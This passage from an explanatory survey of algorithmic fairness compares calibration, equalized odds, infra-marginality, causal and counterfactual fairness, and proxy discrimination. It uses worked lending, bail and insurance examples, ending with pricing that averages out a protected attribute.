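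Suppose the lender in the first table finds better data on group 0 and cuts the average shortfall of repayers there from 0.42 to 0.18. The shortfall in group 1 is 0.15, and it would be 0.2 if everyone in that group got a score of 0.8. The lender can therefore raise it to 0.18 by discarding the records of a random 60% of group 1 and giving those people a score of 0.8. All of them, including the best risks, would then fall below the lender's cut-off of 0.82. The gap between the average scores of defaulters in the two groups would also grow, since the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.72 in group 1, while in group 0 it would be 0.18.

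Even this compromise is impossible with the original data, because group 0's repayers have an average shortfall of 0.42 and discarding information can't raise group 1's above 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, where the compromise is possible, no calibrated method achieves it with fewer errors than this random withholding. They think most practitioners would object to the withholding, especially in medicine or criminal justice, and suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

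Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, take a more promising approach, requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for decisions made at one known cut-off. The proof that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict doesn't rule this out, because it applies both criteria to the same quantity. Even if two groups have quite different scores, the same share of each group's repayers can fall above a particular cut-off, and so can the same share of each group's defaulters.

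The main condition is that, in each group, people above the cut-off must repay at least as often as the cut-off implies, and people below it must repay less often than that. Otherwise, no score that matched actual repayment rates could have put them on those sides of the cut-off.

Scenario I shows why this depends on good information. The lender's cut-off is a 50% chance of repayment. If it accepts everyone with a record above 0, the error rates are equal, but only 42% of the people it accepts from group −1 repay, so a calibrated score would have to place them, on average, below the cut-off. Raising the threshold on the record until accepted members of group −1 repay often enough doesn't help, because most of the people refused from group +1 would then be good risks. But if the noise in the record falls from 1 to 0.5, a threshold of 0 works. Accepted members of group −1 then repay 85% of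 the time, refused members of group +1 would repay only 15% of the time, and the lender can give both sets of people calibrated scores on the correct side of 50%.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward County data with a cut-off of 54%, and produced new COMPAS scores that were calibrated for both races and gave equal error rates. They also tested it on American survey data, predicting whether people with and without education beyond secondary school could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. In this test, they equalized only the true positive rates. Using the most accurate scores, a lender would approve 79.5% of reliable payers in the more educated group and 66.1% in the other. Using the adjusted scores, it would approve 72.7% in both, and its losses would be about 3% higher.

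The statistically optimal predictor still generally fails equalized odds. The method for correcting this replaces the predictor's scores with less accurate ones, partly at random, and changes some of its decisions. Chouldechova's formula implies that precision must then differ between the groups, so a version of COMPAS adjusted this way would satisfy ProPublica's test but fail Northpointe's.

### Equal standards, unequal error rates

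Corbett-Davies and Goel question whether unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness. The lender in the first table applies the same cut-off to everyone, yet it approves 90% of repayers in group 1 and only 36% in group 0. The rates differ only because 800 people in group 1 have the higher score, compared with 200 in group 0.

This is called the problem of infra-marginality. The people at the margin are those right at the cut-off, and how a lender treats them shows what standard it applies. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, so they also depend on how many safe and risky applicants each group contains. If 1,000 more people from group 0 applied, all with a 90% chance of repaying, the group's true positive rate would rise from 36% to 77% and its false positive rate from 4% to 20%, even though the lender had not changed how it treats anyone.

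Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. In a bail decision, the threshold is the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If that benefit is twice the harm, a judge should detain people with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime. Equalizing error rates means detaining some people below the threshold or releasing some above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt the group it is supposed to help, because most victims of violent crime know the offender, so releasing a high-risk person often endangers people from the same community.

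They allow exceptions. Detention may do more damage in one community than another, which could justify different thresholds. A bank might also improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different lending standards for different groups.

In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) turned the objection into a measure: the share of people who get a different decision from the one that a single threshold on their true probability would give. In Scenario I, switching from the optimal rule to the record alone would change the decision for 16% of applicants. Biswas and colleagues tested constraints on group disparities, including demographic parity, in simulations and on two real data sets, on incomes and medical expenses. They found that stronger constraints often raised this share.

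The measure requires each person's true probability, which is rarely available, so Biswas and colleagues used estimates from a fuller set of features instead. A more basic problem is that a person's probability of repaying depends on what the lender knows. In Scenario I, two people with a record of 0 have an 88% and a 12% chance of repaying because the lender knows their groups and little else. A lender who applies a single threshold treats them differently, which is fair by this standard, but anyone who considers that profiling will not accept the standard as neutral.

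Baer and colleagues also object that equalized odds groups borrowers by whether they repaid, which depends partly on events nobody can foresee, such as an illness or a factory closing. Two borrowers may each have an 80% chance of repaying when they apply, but if only one repays, equalized odds puts them in separate categories. Hardt and colleagues had argued in its favour that a perfect predictor satisfies it, but no lender can predict perfectly. The best a lender can do is to know each person's true probability of repaying, and a lender that knew this would usually still fail equalized odds.

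They also doubt that Scenario I is typical. In that scenario, the record depends on the group only through the outcome, much as a symptom depends on a disease. Most features that lenders use, such as income, help cause the outcome. When such features differ between groups, a score based on them will generally fail equalized odds even if it doesn't use group membership.

### Who pays for uncertainty

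Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds can move a lender away from its best estimates. They defend it by asking who should bear the consequences when those estimates are poor. Under the optimal rule in Scenario I, half of the good payers in group −1 lose out because the lender cannot tell them apart from the defaulters in their group. These good payers can do little about this, but the lender can collect better information. Hardt and colleagues say that equalized odds transfers the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker.

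Equalized odds causes a lender with poor information to make more mistakes. Without the requirement, a lender with a noisy record can also use group membership. Halving the noise in the record from 1 to 0.5 then cuts its mistakes from 8.0 to 1.3 per 100 applicants. Under equalized odds, the lender must rely on the record alone. The same improvement cuts its mistakes from 15.9 to 2.3 per 100, so it gains about twice as much from better records.

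The incentive also protects small groups. A lender that only maximizes profit may decide that learning to recognize good risks among a few hundred applicants isn't worth the expense, and may refuse them all. Under equalized odds, the lender can be no more accurate for the majority than for the group it predicts worst, so predicting poorly for a small group reduces its profit from every group.

The distribution of risk in each group depends partly on how much the lender knows about the applicants. This answers part of the infra-marginality objection, which treats the distribution as a fact about the applicants alone. If the lender has only vague information about a group, everyone in it looks like a middling risk, and the lender refuses the good payers among them when it applies the same threshold to everyone.

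However, applicants also bear some of the burden. When the lender switches to the record alone in Scenario I, the share of good payers it refuses falls from 50% to 16% in group −1 but rises from 2% to 16% in group +1. The number of people in group −1 who get a loan and default rises from 20 to 140 per 1,000 applicants, and they face fees, penalties and damaged credit. Better records would reduce all of these harms. If the lender can't get them, the requirement still redistributes the mistakes and increases their number, but the incentive can't lead to better records.

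## Why error statistics cannot show whether a predictor is profiling

In Scenario I, the lender's optimal score adds group membership to a person's record, which is why it looks like profiling. Hardt and colleagues contrast it with Scenario II, in which the lender knows each applicant's wealth, X₃. Wealth differs between the groups, but the chance of repaying depends on wealth alone:

$$P(Y=y \mid X_3=x_3, A=a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2yx_3)}$$

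The group, a, does not appear on the right-hand side, so people with the same wealth have the same chance of repaying whichever group they belong to. On this scale of wealth, that chance is 50% at 0, 88% at +1 and 12% at −1. In group +1, 88% of people have wealth around +2, and in group −1, 88% have wealth around −2. Everyone else has wealth around 0.

The lender's optimal score is X₃. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lender approves everyone whose wealth is above 0, without needing to know anyone's group.

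Yet in each group, this score approves repayers and defaulters at the same rates as the optimal score in Scenario I, so it violates equalized odds to the same degree. The violation occurs because repayment is only a rough guide to wealth. Some poor people repay and some rich people default, so repayers in the poorer group are still poorer, on average, than repayers in the richer group, and a score based on wealth ranks them lower.

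In Scenario II, the best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₃ − A. A cut-off of 0 on this score requires wealth above +1 in group +1 but only above −1 in group −1. The lender refuses someone in group +1 with wealth of 0.9, who has an 86% chance of repaying, and approves someone in group −1 with wealth of −0.9, who has a 14% chance. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". Equalized odds requires the lender to ignore the group in Scenario I but to start using it in Scenario II.

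### Identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues prove that four quantities have the same joint distribution in both scenarios: the group A, the outcome Y, the optimal score R\* and the best score that satisfies equalized odds, R̃. In other words, every combination of the four is equally common in both. The proof builds up the distribution one piece at a time:

1. **Group.** Half of the applicants belong to each group in both scenarios.
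2. **Optimal score, given the group.** In Scenario I, the score is the group plus the record, and records centre on +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. In group +1, the 88% who repay therefore have scores around 2, and the 12% who default have scores around 0. Wealth in group +1 has the same distribution in Scenario II. The same is true of group −1.
3. **Outcome, given the score and the group.** In Scenario I, the log-odds of repayment are 2(a + x₂), which is twice the score. In Scenario II they are 2x₃, also twice the score. Once the lender knows the score, the group adds nothing in either scenario.
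4. **Equalized-odds score.** In Scenario I, this is the record alone, which equals R\* − A. In Scenario II it is wealth minus group, which also equals R\* − A.

The first three steps fix the joint distribution of group, score and outcome, because

$$P(A, R^*, Y) = P(A)\,P(R^* \mid A)\,P(Y \mid R^*, A)$$

The fourth adds R̃, which is the same function of R\* and A in both scenarios.

Error rates, approval rates, precision, measures of calibration and any other statistics based on these quantities therefore have the same values in both scenarios. Hardt and colleagues call tests that use only such statistics oblivious, and other researchers call them observational. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was observational, since it compared scores, race and later arrests. More data only makes the estimates of these statistics more precise. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026)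 notes that criteria such as equalized odds cannot reveal what causes a disparity, even with unlimited data.

Seeing the features doesn't help much either. Suppose an auditor has a spreadsheet with columns for group, record and wealth, and finds that wealth equals record plus group in every row. The lender may have measured wealth and subtracted group to get the record column, or measured the record and added group to get the wealth column. The numbers fit both explanations, so the auditor has to find out where the columns came from.

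However, the proof relies on carefully chosen numbers. The two scenarios can produce the same data only if some influences cancel out exactly, which statisticians call a violation of faithfulness. Otherwise, patterns in the data could sometimes distinguish them. Baer and colleagues point out that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone designs the variables to produce it. But people do design predictors, and subtracting the group from wealth is a deliberate cancellation. The result therefore rules out a statistical test that always works, but the data may still provide useful evidence in a particular case.

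### Four kinds of score

Together, the two scenarios cover all four combinations of using or ignoring the group and passing or failing equalized odds. The lower rows give the statistics that both scores in a column share.

| | Fails equalized odds | Satisfies equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the group** | Record plus group (Scenario I) | Wealth minus group (Scenario II) |
| **Ignores the group** | Wealth (Scenario II) | Record alone (Scenario I) |
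| Correct predictions | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| Repayers approved, group +1 and group −1 | 97.7% and 50% | 84.1% and 84.1% |
| Defaulters approved, group +1 and group −1 | 50% and 2.3% | 15.9% and 15.9% |

Error statistics show whether a predictor's error rates differ between groups, but a complaint about profiling usually concerns whether it judges people by their group. A regulator who took unequal error rates as proof of profiling would wrongly accuse the lender that looks only at wealth. The same regulator would miss the lender that demands more wealth from one group than from the other by taking its equal error rates as proof of innocence. Hardt and colleagues accept that passing their test doesn't prove a predictor fair and that failing it doesn't prove it unfair. They recommend using it to find cases that need a closer look.

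A score can fail equalized odds even when it contains no information about the group. Baer and colleagues give the example of a loan's interest rate, which affects repayment but is unrelated to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender assigns a low or a high rate by coin toss. In group 1, 90% of borrowers repay at the low rate and 80% at the high rate, while in group 0, 60% repay at the low rate and 20% at the high rate. A predictor that labels borrowers with the low rate as repayers and the rest as defaulters has a true positive rate of 53% in group 1 (90 of every 170 repayers) and 75% in group 0 (60 of every 80). The rate affects repayment more in group 0, so a larger share of that group's repayers got the low rate.

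### Assumptions about causes

The scenarios differ in what causes what. In Scenario I, group membership affects whether people repay, which in turn affects their records (A → Y → X₂). In Scenario II, group membership affects wealth, which in turn affects repayment (A → X₃ → Y). These diagrams, called causal graphs, imply different results if someone intervenes. Giving money to randomly chosen applicants in Scenario II would raise their repayment rate, but editing people's records in Scenario I would not change their repayment.

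*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses causal graphs to define two kinds of discrimination. It starts with the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. A 1975 study found that women had applied to more competitive departments and, after adjusting for this, were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men.

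In this case, department choice is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows in the graph leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

If wealth counts as a resolving variable, the optimal score in Scenario II has no unresolved discrimination, because the group affects the score only through wealth. The optimal score in Scenario I does have it, because the group affects the score directly. Since the two scores have identical statistics, Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that no observational test can detect unresolved discrimination in general.

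The analyst has to choose which variables count as resolving, because the graph does not determine this. Someone who blames past discrimination for the wealth gap may not accept wealth as resolving, and then the wealth score would show unresolved discrimination too. The criterion becomes a causal version of demographic parity if the analyst accepts no resolving variables, and a causal version of equalized odds if the analyst accepts only the outcome.

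Their other criterion, proxy discrimination, accepts every path from the group to the score except those through a named proxy, such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home. A score R avoids discrimination based on a proxy P if changing the proxy would not change the distribution of scores:

$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'$$

Here "do" means an intervention, such as changing the name on a job application. Comparing applicants who already have different names is not enough, because they may differ in other ways.

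Under this definition, leaving out the proxy is sometimes a mistake. Suppose that applicants with foreign-sounding names each have two years less work experience than they would otherwise have, because employers turned them down over their names. An employer that scores applicants by experience is still influenced by names, even if it never sees them. To remove the influence, it has to know who has such a name and add two years to their experience. Ignoring the proxy is enough only if the proxy doesn't affect the other features.

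Other researchers use the term differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that there is no single clear definition.

### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the person they would have been in another group. Write Ŷ(g) for the prediction that a person would receive as a member of group g. For someone with features x who actually belongs to group a, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies

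$$P(\hat{Y}(a')=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}(a)=y \mid x, a)$$

for every prediction y and every other group a′. To apply the definition, an analyst uses what is known about a person to estimate the background factors that the group does not affect, changes the person's group in the causal model, and recalculates everything that the group affects. The prediction should have the same distribution as before.

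Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges members of this race, even though it never asks about race. If it knows both race and car colour, it can separate the two reasons for choosing a red car and charge only for aggressiveness. In a simple linear model, ordinary regression on both variables does this, so using race makes the insurer's prices counterfactually fair.

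All four scores in the table fail this test. In both scenarios, nothing else in the graph affects group membership, so a counterfactually fair predictor must approve both groups at the same rate. Even the scores that satisfy equalized odds approve 76% of group +1 and 24% of group −1.

A perfect predictor also fails if group membership affects repayment. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence, while Hardt and colleagues treat the perfect predictor as clearly acceptable. Suppose a prejudiced employer rejects a qualified applicant, who would then be unable to repay a loan. If a bank correctly predicts the default and refuses the loan, the applicant loses both the job and the loan because of the employer's prejudice.

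Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal model adds little, because every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity and any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that demographic parity concerns only group totals, while counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. For example, a lender might approve only the taller half of one group and only the shorter half of the other. If group membership doesn't affect height, the approval rates are equal, but nearly everyone would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group.

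Path-specific fairness is less strict than counterfactual fairness because it lets an institution decide which effects of group membership are legitimate. An admissions committee might allow race to affect its decisions through students' preparation for college but not through cultural bias in a test. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) simulates interventions under varying assumptions to measure harm along the paths an institution has ruled out. It builds on a finding by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim that observational criteria can miss real discrimination and raise false alarms.

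A predictor can also move closer to counterfactual fairness and further from equalized odds. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on photographs of faces in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*. They used an image editor to change features such as facial hair and jawlines so that men looked like women and vice versa. Human annotators then removed the poor results. The classifiers had to recognize blond hair in one set of photographs and smiles in another.

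| | Predictions that changed with apparent sex | Largest gap in equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Blond hair, trained to ignore the edits | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| Smiling, ordinary training | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Smiling, trained to ignore the edits | 9.2% | 8.7 points |

Jung and colleagues attribute the result to features, such as hair length, that correlate with sex but are not caused by sex characteristics. The edits did not change these features, so a classifier could pass the counterfactual test while still relying on them. When the researchers reduced this reliance, the classifiers did well on both measures.

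### Disagreements about the graph

Causal criteria are reliable only if the causal graph is correct, which the data often cannot confirm. Silva notes that two causal models can make the same predictions for all observations, and even for all experiments, but differ in which predictors are counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to the same person in another group, and nobody can observe one person in both. A critic can therefore take a predictor that satisfies demographic parity but ignores counterfactuals, and find a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor is unfair.

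Two honest assessors may also disagree about which causal graph is correct. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, shows that they can then reach different verdicts on the same fairness criterion. *Causal Humility* (2026) treats this uncertainty as a problem for governance, because a causal claim can determine which disparities count as discrimination and where an institution should intervene. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies a more cautious method to reoffending risk scores, working out the range of answers that the data allow when they do not support a single one.

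Kilbertus and colleagues admit that their method requires a valid causal graph, but they see an advantage in making people state assumptions that others can challenge. For example, a lender might say that wealth affects repayment and that it is fair to consider wealth. People can dispute these two claims separately, but neither appears in a table of error rates.

It is also unclear what it means for race or sex to be a cause. Statisticians have a slogan, "no causation without manipulation", and no experiment can change a person's race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness first requires choosing which imagined worlds to consider and how close they are to the real one. For a black applicant, the comparison depends on whether she would have grown up in the same neighborhood, gone to the same school and had the same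 parents if she had been white.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing how a decision maker perceives race, for example by putting different names on identical job applications. This measures how the decision maker treats applicants, but it can't show how race has already affected their schooling or wealth. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly focus on proxies, because it is much clearer what it means to change a person's name than their race.

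### Causal fairness can make decisions worse

Even with a correct graph, applying causal criteria can lead to worse outcomes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulates a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The admissions committee sees only race and test scores. All its members want more graduates, and some also want to admit more students from the disadvantaged group.

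The researchers found the best policy under each of several causal criteria. In every case, another policy that admitted no more students would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They also proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies most of these criteria has an alternative that every committee member would prefer. One of the criteria is a causal version of equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. The result applies to ordinary equalized odds too, so it gives no reason to prefer error statistics to causal criteria.

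Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme effect in the simulation, forcing the college to admit students by lottery. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 60% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires this applicant's chance to average 60% over all the test scores they might have had as a member of the other group. Nobody has a chance above 60%, so every one of those scores must give a 60% chance. If every score was possible for this applicant, everyone in the other group must have a 60% chance. Everyone else in the applicant's own group must then have a 60% chance too, because all their possible counterparts do.

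If changing race would move everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the criterion without a lottery by setting different cut-offs for the two groups. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform effect is unlikely. Some versions of path-specific fairness also avoid the lottery because they compare averages over broader sets of applicants. But they usually still lead to policies every committee member would reject.

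The proof compares policies only by their results, in this example the number of graduates and the diversity of the class. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to treat an applicant differently because of race may accept worse results to avoid it. The proof shows that following this principle can lead to worse results, but it does not refute the principle. Nilforoshan and colleagues favour choosing policies by their consequences, which still requires causal reasoning about what each policy would do.

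### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Equalized odds and accuracy both trust the recorded outcome, even when it is a biased one, such as arrests standing in for offenses.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit an offense. The police arrest 40% of the offenders in group 1, 80% of those in group 0, and nobody else, so there are 120 arrests in group 1 and 240 in group 0. The table compares a perfect predictor of arrests with a perfect predictor of offenses.

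| | Checked against arrests | Checked against offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of arrests | No errors in either group | Flags 40% of offenders in group 1 and 80% in group 0 |
| Perfect predictor of offenses | Flags 20% of people without an arrest in group 1 and 8% in group 0 | No errors in either group |

An auditor who has only the arrest record will therefore pass the predictor that repeats the bias in policing and fail the one that makes no mistakes about who offends.

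Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a city sends more police to some neighborhoods and then uses arrests to decide where to send police. They note that equal opportunity does not correct bias already in the data. Their solution is to include differences in policing in the causal model, but this requires knowing how large those differences are, which the arrest figures alone cannot show. The police would also make 120 arrests in group 1 and 240 in group 0 if 150 people in group 1 and 300 in group 0 had offended and the police caught 80% of offenders in both groups.

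Evidence from outside the arrest record can help show how well arrests reflect offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research that compared arrests for violent crimes with victims' descriptions of offenders and with people's own reports of offending. The racial mix was similar in all three, which suggests that these arrests are a fairly reliable record. Drug arrests are much less reliable, because black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who do. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore suggest predicting arrests for violence instead of arrests for any crime. The problem is smaller in lending, because the recorded outcome, a missed payment, is what the lender wants to predict.

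Bias in the features is easier to correct than bias in the outcome. If a black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, the black defendant will probably have more drug arrests. A model that ignores race will then overestimate his risk of violence. If the record of violent crime is accurate, a model that uses race can learn to correct this error by giving less weight to black defendants' drug arrests.

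Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, argue that the right fairness test depends on how accurate people believe the record is. They want to prevent a model from treating the groups more differently than the real difference between them justifies. Equalized odds achieves this if the record is accurate, but demographic parity is the right test if the recorded difference comes entirely from bias. Since neither belief is likely to be exactly true, they also propose a test for cases in between, which requires the user to specify how biased the record is. In the example above, biased policing could explain anywhere from none to all of the difference in arrests, and the arrest record cannot narrow that range.

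## Dropping the attribute and the proxies that remain

Many lenders and insurers try to avoid profiling by leaving the protected attribute out of their models, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues reject this approach because of redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting the attribute from other features. A surname, postcode or occupation can reveal much of the information the lender left out.

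Sometimes a combination of features reveals a person's group when no single feature does. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example from a widely used set of German credit records. No woman in the data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so these two facts together identify an applicant as a man. One applicant's good rating followed entirely from his age, savings, marital status, reason for borrowing and the length of his last loan. These facts don't include his sex, but every applicant in the data who shares them is a man.

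If the other features reveal the group exactly, deleting the group attribute need not change any decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that any rule based on the features x and the group a can then be rewritten to make the same decisions from x alone, by replacing a with the calculation that recovers it. Sonna and Grastien prove the related result that whenever a proxy exists, one can build two rules that agree about every real applicant, although only one of them uses the protected attribute.

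### Where the attribute's weight goes

Usually the other features reveal the group only in part. In a linear model, a short calculation shows how much of the attribute's influence they pick up. Suppose the outcome is

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma A + \varepsilon$$

where ε is unrelated to X and A. If an analyst drops A and fits a line to X alone, the weight on X is cov(X, Y)/var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives

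$$\text{weight on } X \text{ without } A = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,A)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}$$

The feature keeps its own weight, β, and takes on part of the attribute's weight, γ. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers drive sports cars and half drive small cars. Men make up 90% of the sports-car drivers and 10% of the small-car drivers. A woman with a small car costs the insurer €400 a year in claims. A sports car adds €200, and so does being a man. For a yes-or-no feature, cov(X, A)/var(X) is the difference between the shares of men in the two groups, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An insurer that ignores sex therefore charges €420 for a small car and 200 + 0.8 × 200 = €360 more for a sports car. A woman with a sports car pays €780, although drivers like her cost only €600.

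Dropping the attribute can also lower a proxy's weight, even below zero. Suppose that belonging to a savings club raises a person's chance of repaying a loan by 10 percentage points, and belonging to group 1 raises it by 20. If group 1 makes up 10% of the club's members and 90% of everyone else, dropping group from the model lowers the weight on membership from 10 points to 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6. The lender would then count membership against applicants, even though it makes people in both groups more likely to repay.

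With several features, each one takes on the attribute's weight multiplied by its own weight in a regression that predicts the attribute from the remaining features. The model, in effect, replaces the attribute with its best guess. The same is true beyond linear models, because the optimal score without the attribute is

$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_a r^*(x,a)\,P(A=a \mid X=x)$$

When a model is trained without the protected attribute, a person's score is an average of the scores they would get in each group, weighted by how likely someone with their features is to belong to that group. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an inference about protected characteristics is implicit in an insurance price set this way. The insurer doesn't have to calculate anyone's probable sex or race, or intend to use it.

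### A noisy proxy

Suppose the lender in Scenario I deletes the group but keeps a proxy, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The proxy takes the values −1 and +1 and matches the applicant's group 90% of the time. Once the group is known, the proxy gives no further information about repayment or the record.

Among people with a proxy of +1, the share who repay is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119, or 80.5%. This gives log-odds of 1.42, compared with 2 for people known to belong to group +1. A person's record still adds 2x₂ to the log-odds, so the lender now approves people with a proxy of +1 if their record is above −0.71, and people with a proxy of −1 if it is above +0.71.

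| Used alongside the record | Cut-offs on the record | Accuracy | Repayers approved, group +1 and group −1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% and 84.1% | 0 points |
| Proxy that matches 70% of the time | −0.31 and +0.31 | 85.3% | 86.0% and 79.9% | 6.1 points |
| Proxy that matches 90% of the time | −0.71 and +0.71 | 89.0% | 92.2% and 64.9% | 27.3 points |
| Proxy that matches 99% of the time | −0.96 and +0.96 | 91.7% | 97.1% and 51.9% | 45.2 points |
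| The group itself | −1 and +1 | 92.0% | 97.7% and 50% | 47.7 points |

With the 90% proxy, deleting the group attribute reduces the gap in true positive rates by less than half. It also creates a new kind of mistake, because a repayer in group +1 whose home language is typical of group −1 has a 61% chance of approval, compared with 96% for other repayers in group +1.

Several weak proxies together can predict group membership as well as one strong proxy. If three features each match the group 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will match it 89.6% of the time. A lender that deletes its strongest proxy may therefore achieve little if it keeps several weaker ones.

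Large gaps also appear in practice. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined a machine-learning algorithm for pretrial release decisions in New York City. Although its training data excluded race and ethnicity, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. This gap accounted for 77% of the overall racial difference in its recommendations. It does not prove that the algorithm was inferring race, because a score based on a feature like wealth in Scenario II can produce the same kind of gap.

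### Three kinds of correlated feature

Whether a lender should remove a feature that correlates with the group depends on why the feature helps prediction. One test is to add the protected attribute to the model and see how the feature's weight changes. This test only concerns prediction, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by what would happen if someone changed the proxy.

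A pure proxy predicts an outcome only by revealing group membership, so its weight falls to zero when the model includes the group itself. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) imagines a bank whose model predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, neither feature improves the prediction. Both had been indirect ways to identify divorced people, who default more often.

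A direct predictor, such as wealth in Scenario II, affects the outcome itself. Its weight stays the same when the attribute is added to the model, and the attribute adds nothing to the prediction. A mixed feature both affects the outcome and indicates the attribute, so it loses only some of its weight. Examples are the sports car and the length of a person's credit history, which helps a lender predict repayment but also indicates age.

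| | Keep it | Drop it | Adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure proxy** (home language) | The lender judges people by group under another name. | The lender loses only what the group would have told it. | Nothing useful remains, so this is the same as dropping it. |
| **Direct predictor** (wealth) | Equally wealthy people get equal scores, but equalized odds fails. | The lender loses real information about repayment. | Equalized odds can hold, but equally wealthy people face different standards. |
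| **Mixed feature** (sports car) | Drivers pay for the car and partly for the sex it suggests. | Drivers of cheaper cars help pay for the claims of others. | Drivers pay only for the car's own effect. |

A feature can change category when the lender adds other features to the model. For instance, a postcode that is a mixed feature may become a pure proxy once the model includes income. Newer kinds of data are often hard to classify. Fagan discusses a study of about 250,000 purchases from a German online retailer, in which customers using Android devices defaulted 1.79% of the time and Mac users 0.69%. The device may reflect a customer's income, which may be associated with race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect proxy discrimination to become a bigger problem as algorithms improve and data sets grow.

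### Deleting features

Some lenders also delete the proxies. This is clearly worthwhile when the model stays just as accurate. In Fagan's hypothetical example, an employer wants to hire the 100 most profitable applicants. If its model includes undergraduate major, the employer would hire 60 men and 40 women. Without that feature, it would hire 50 of each and expect the same total profit, $20 million, so it has no business reason to keep the feature.

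Deleting a mixed feature does cost accuracy. The car insurer could charge everyone €600 and ignore both sex and car type, but the typical difference between a driver's price and expected claims would then rise from €60 to about €190. (These figures are root mean squares, which give more weight to large errors.)

Deletion can also increase disparities when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) considers a decision maker with biased beliefs who receives predictions from a machine. Removing the protected attribute, or a close proxy for it, can make those predictions less informative about how the groups really differ. For example, a manager who underrates women may discount a woman's score if the model did not use sex, but has less reason to do so if it did.

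### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

A less costly method is to use the protected attribute to fit the model and then remove its influence from the predictions. It has three steps:

1. Fit the model to past data, including the protected attribute.
2. Calculate what each person's prediction would be in each group, leaving their other features unchanged.
3. Average these predictions, using the same weights for everyone.

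The result is

$$h(x) = \sum_a r^*(x,a)\,P^*(a)$$

This formula differs from the blind score's only in its weights. The blind score uses P(A = a | X = x), which depends on a person's features and so contains a guess about their group, while the weights P\*(a) are the same for everyone. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that insurers typically use each group's share of the population as its weight, though they could choose other weights that society finds justified.

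In the example, the insurer gives men and women equal weight.

| | Expected claims | Price that ignores sex | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, small car | €400 | €420 | €500 |
| Man, small car | €600 | €420 | €500 |
| Woman, sports car | €600 | €780 | €700 |
| Man, sports car | €800 | €780 | €700 |

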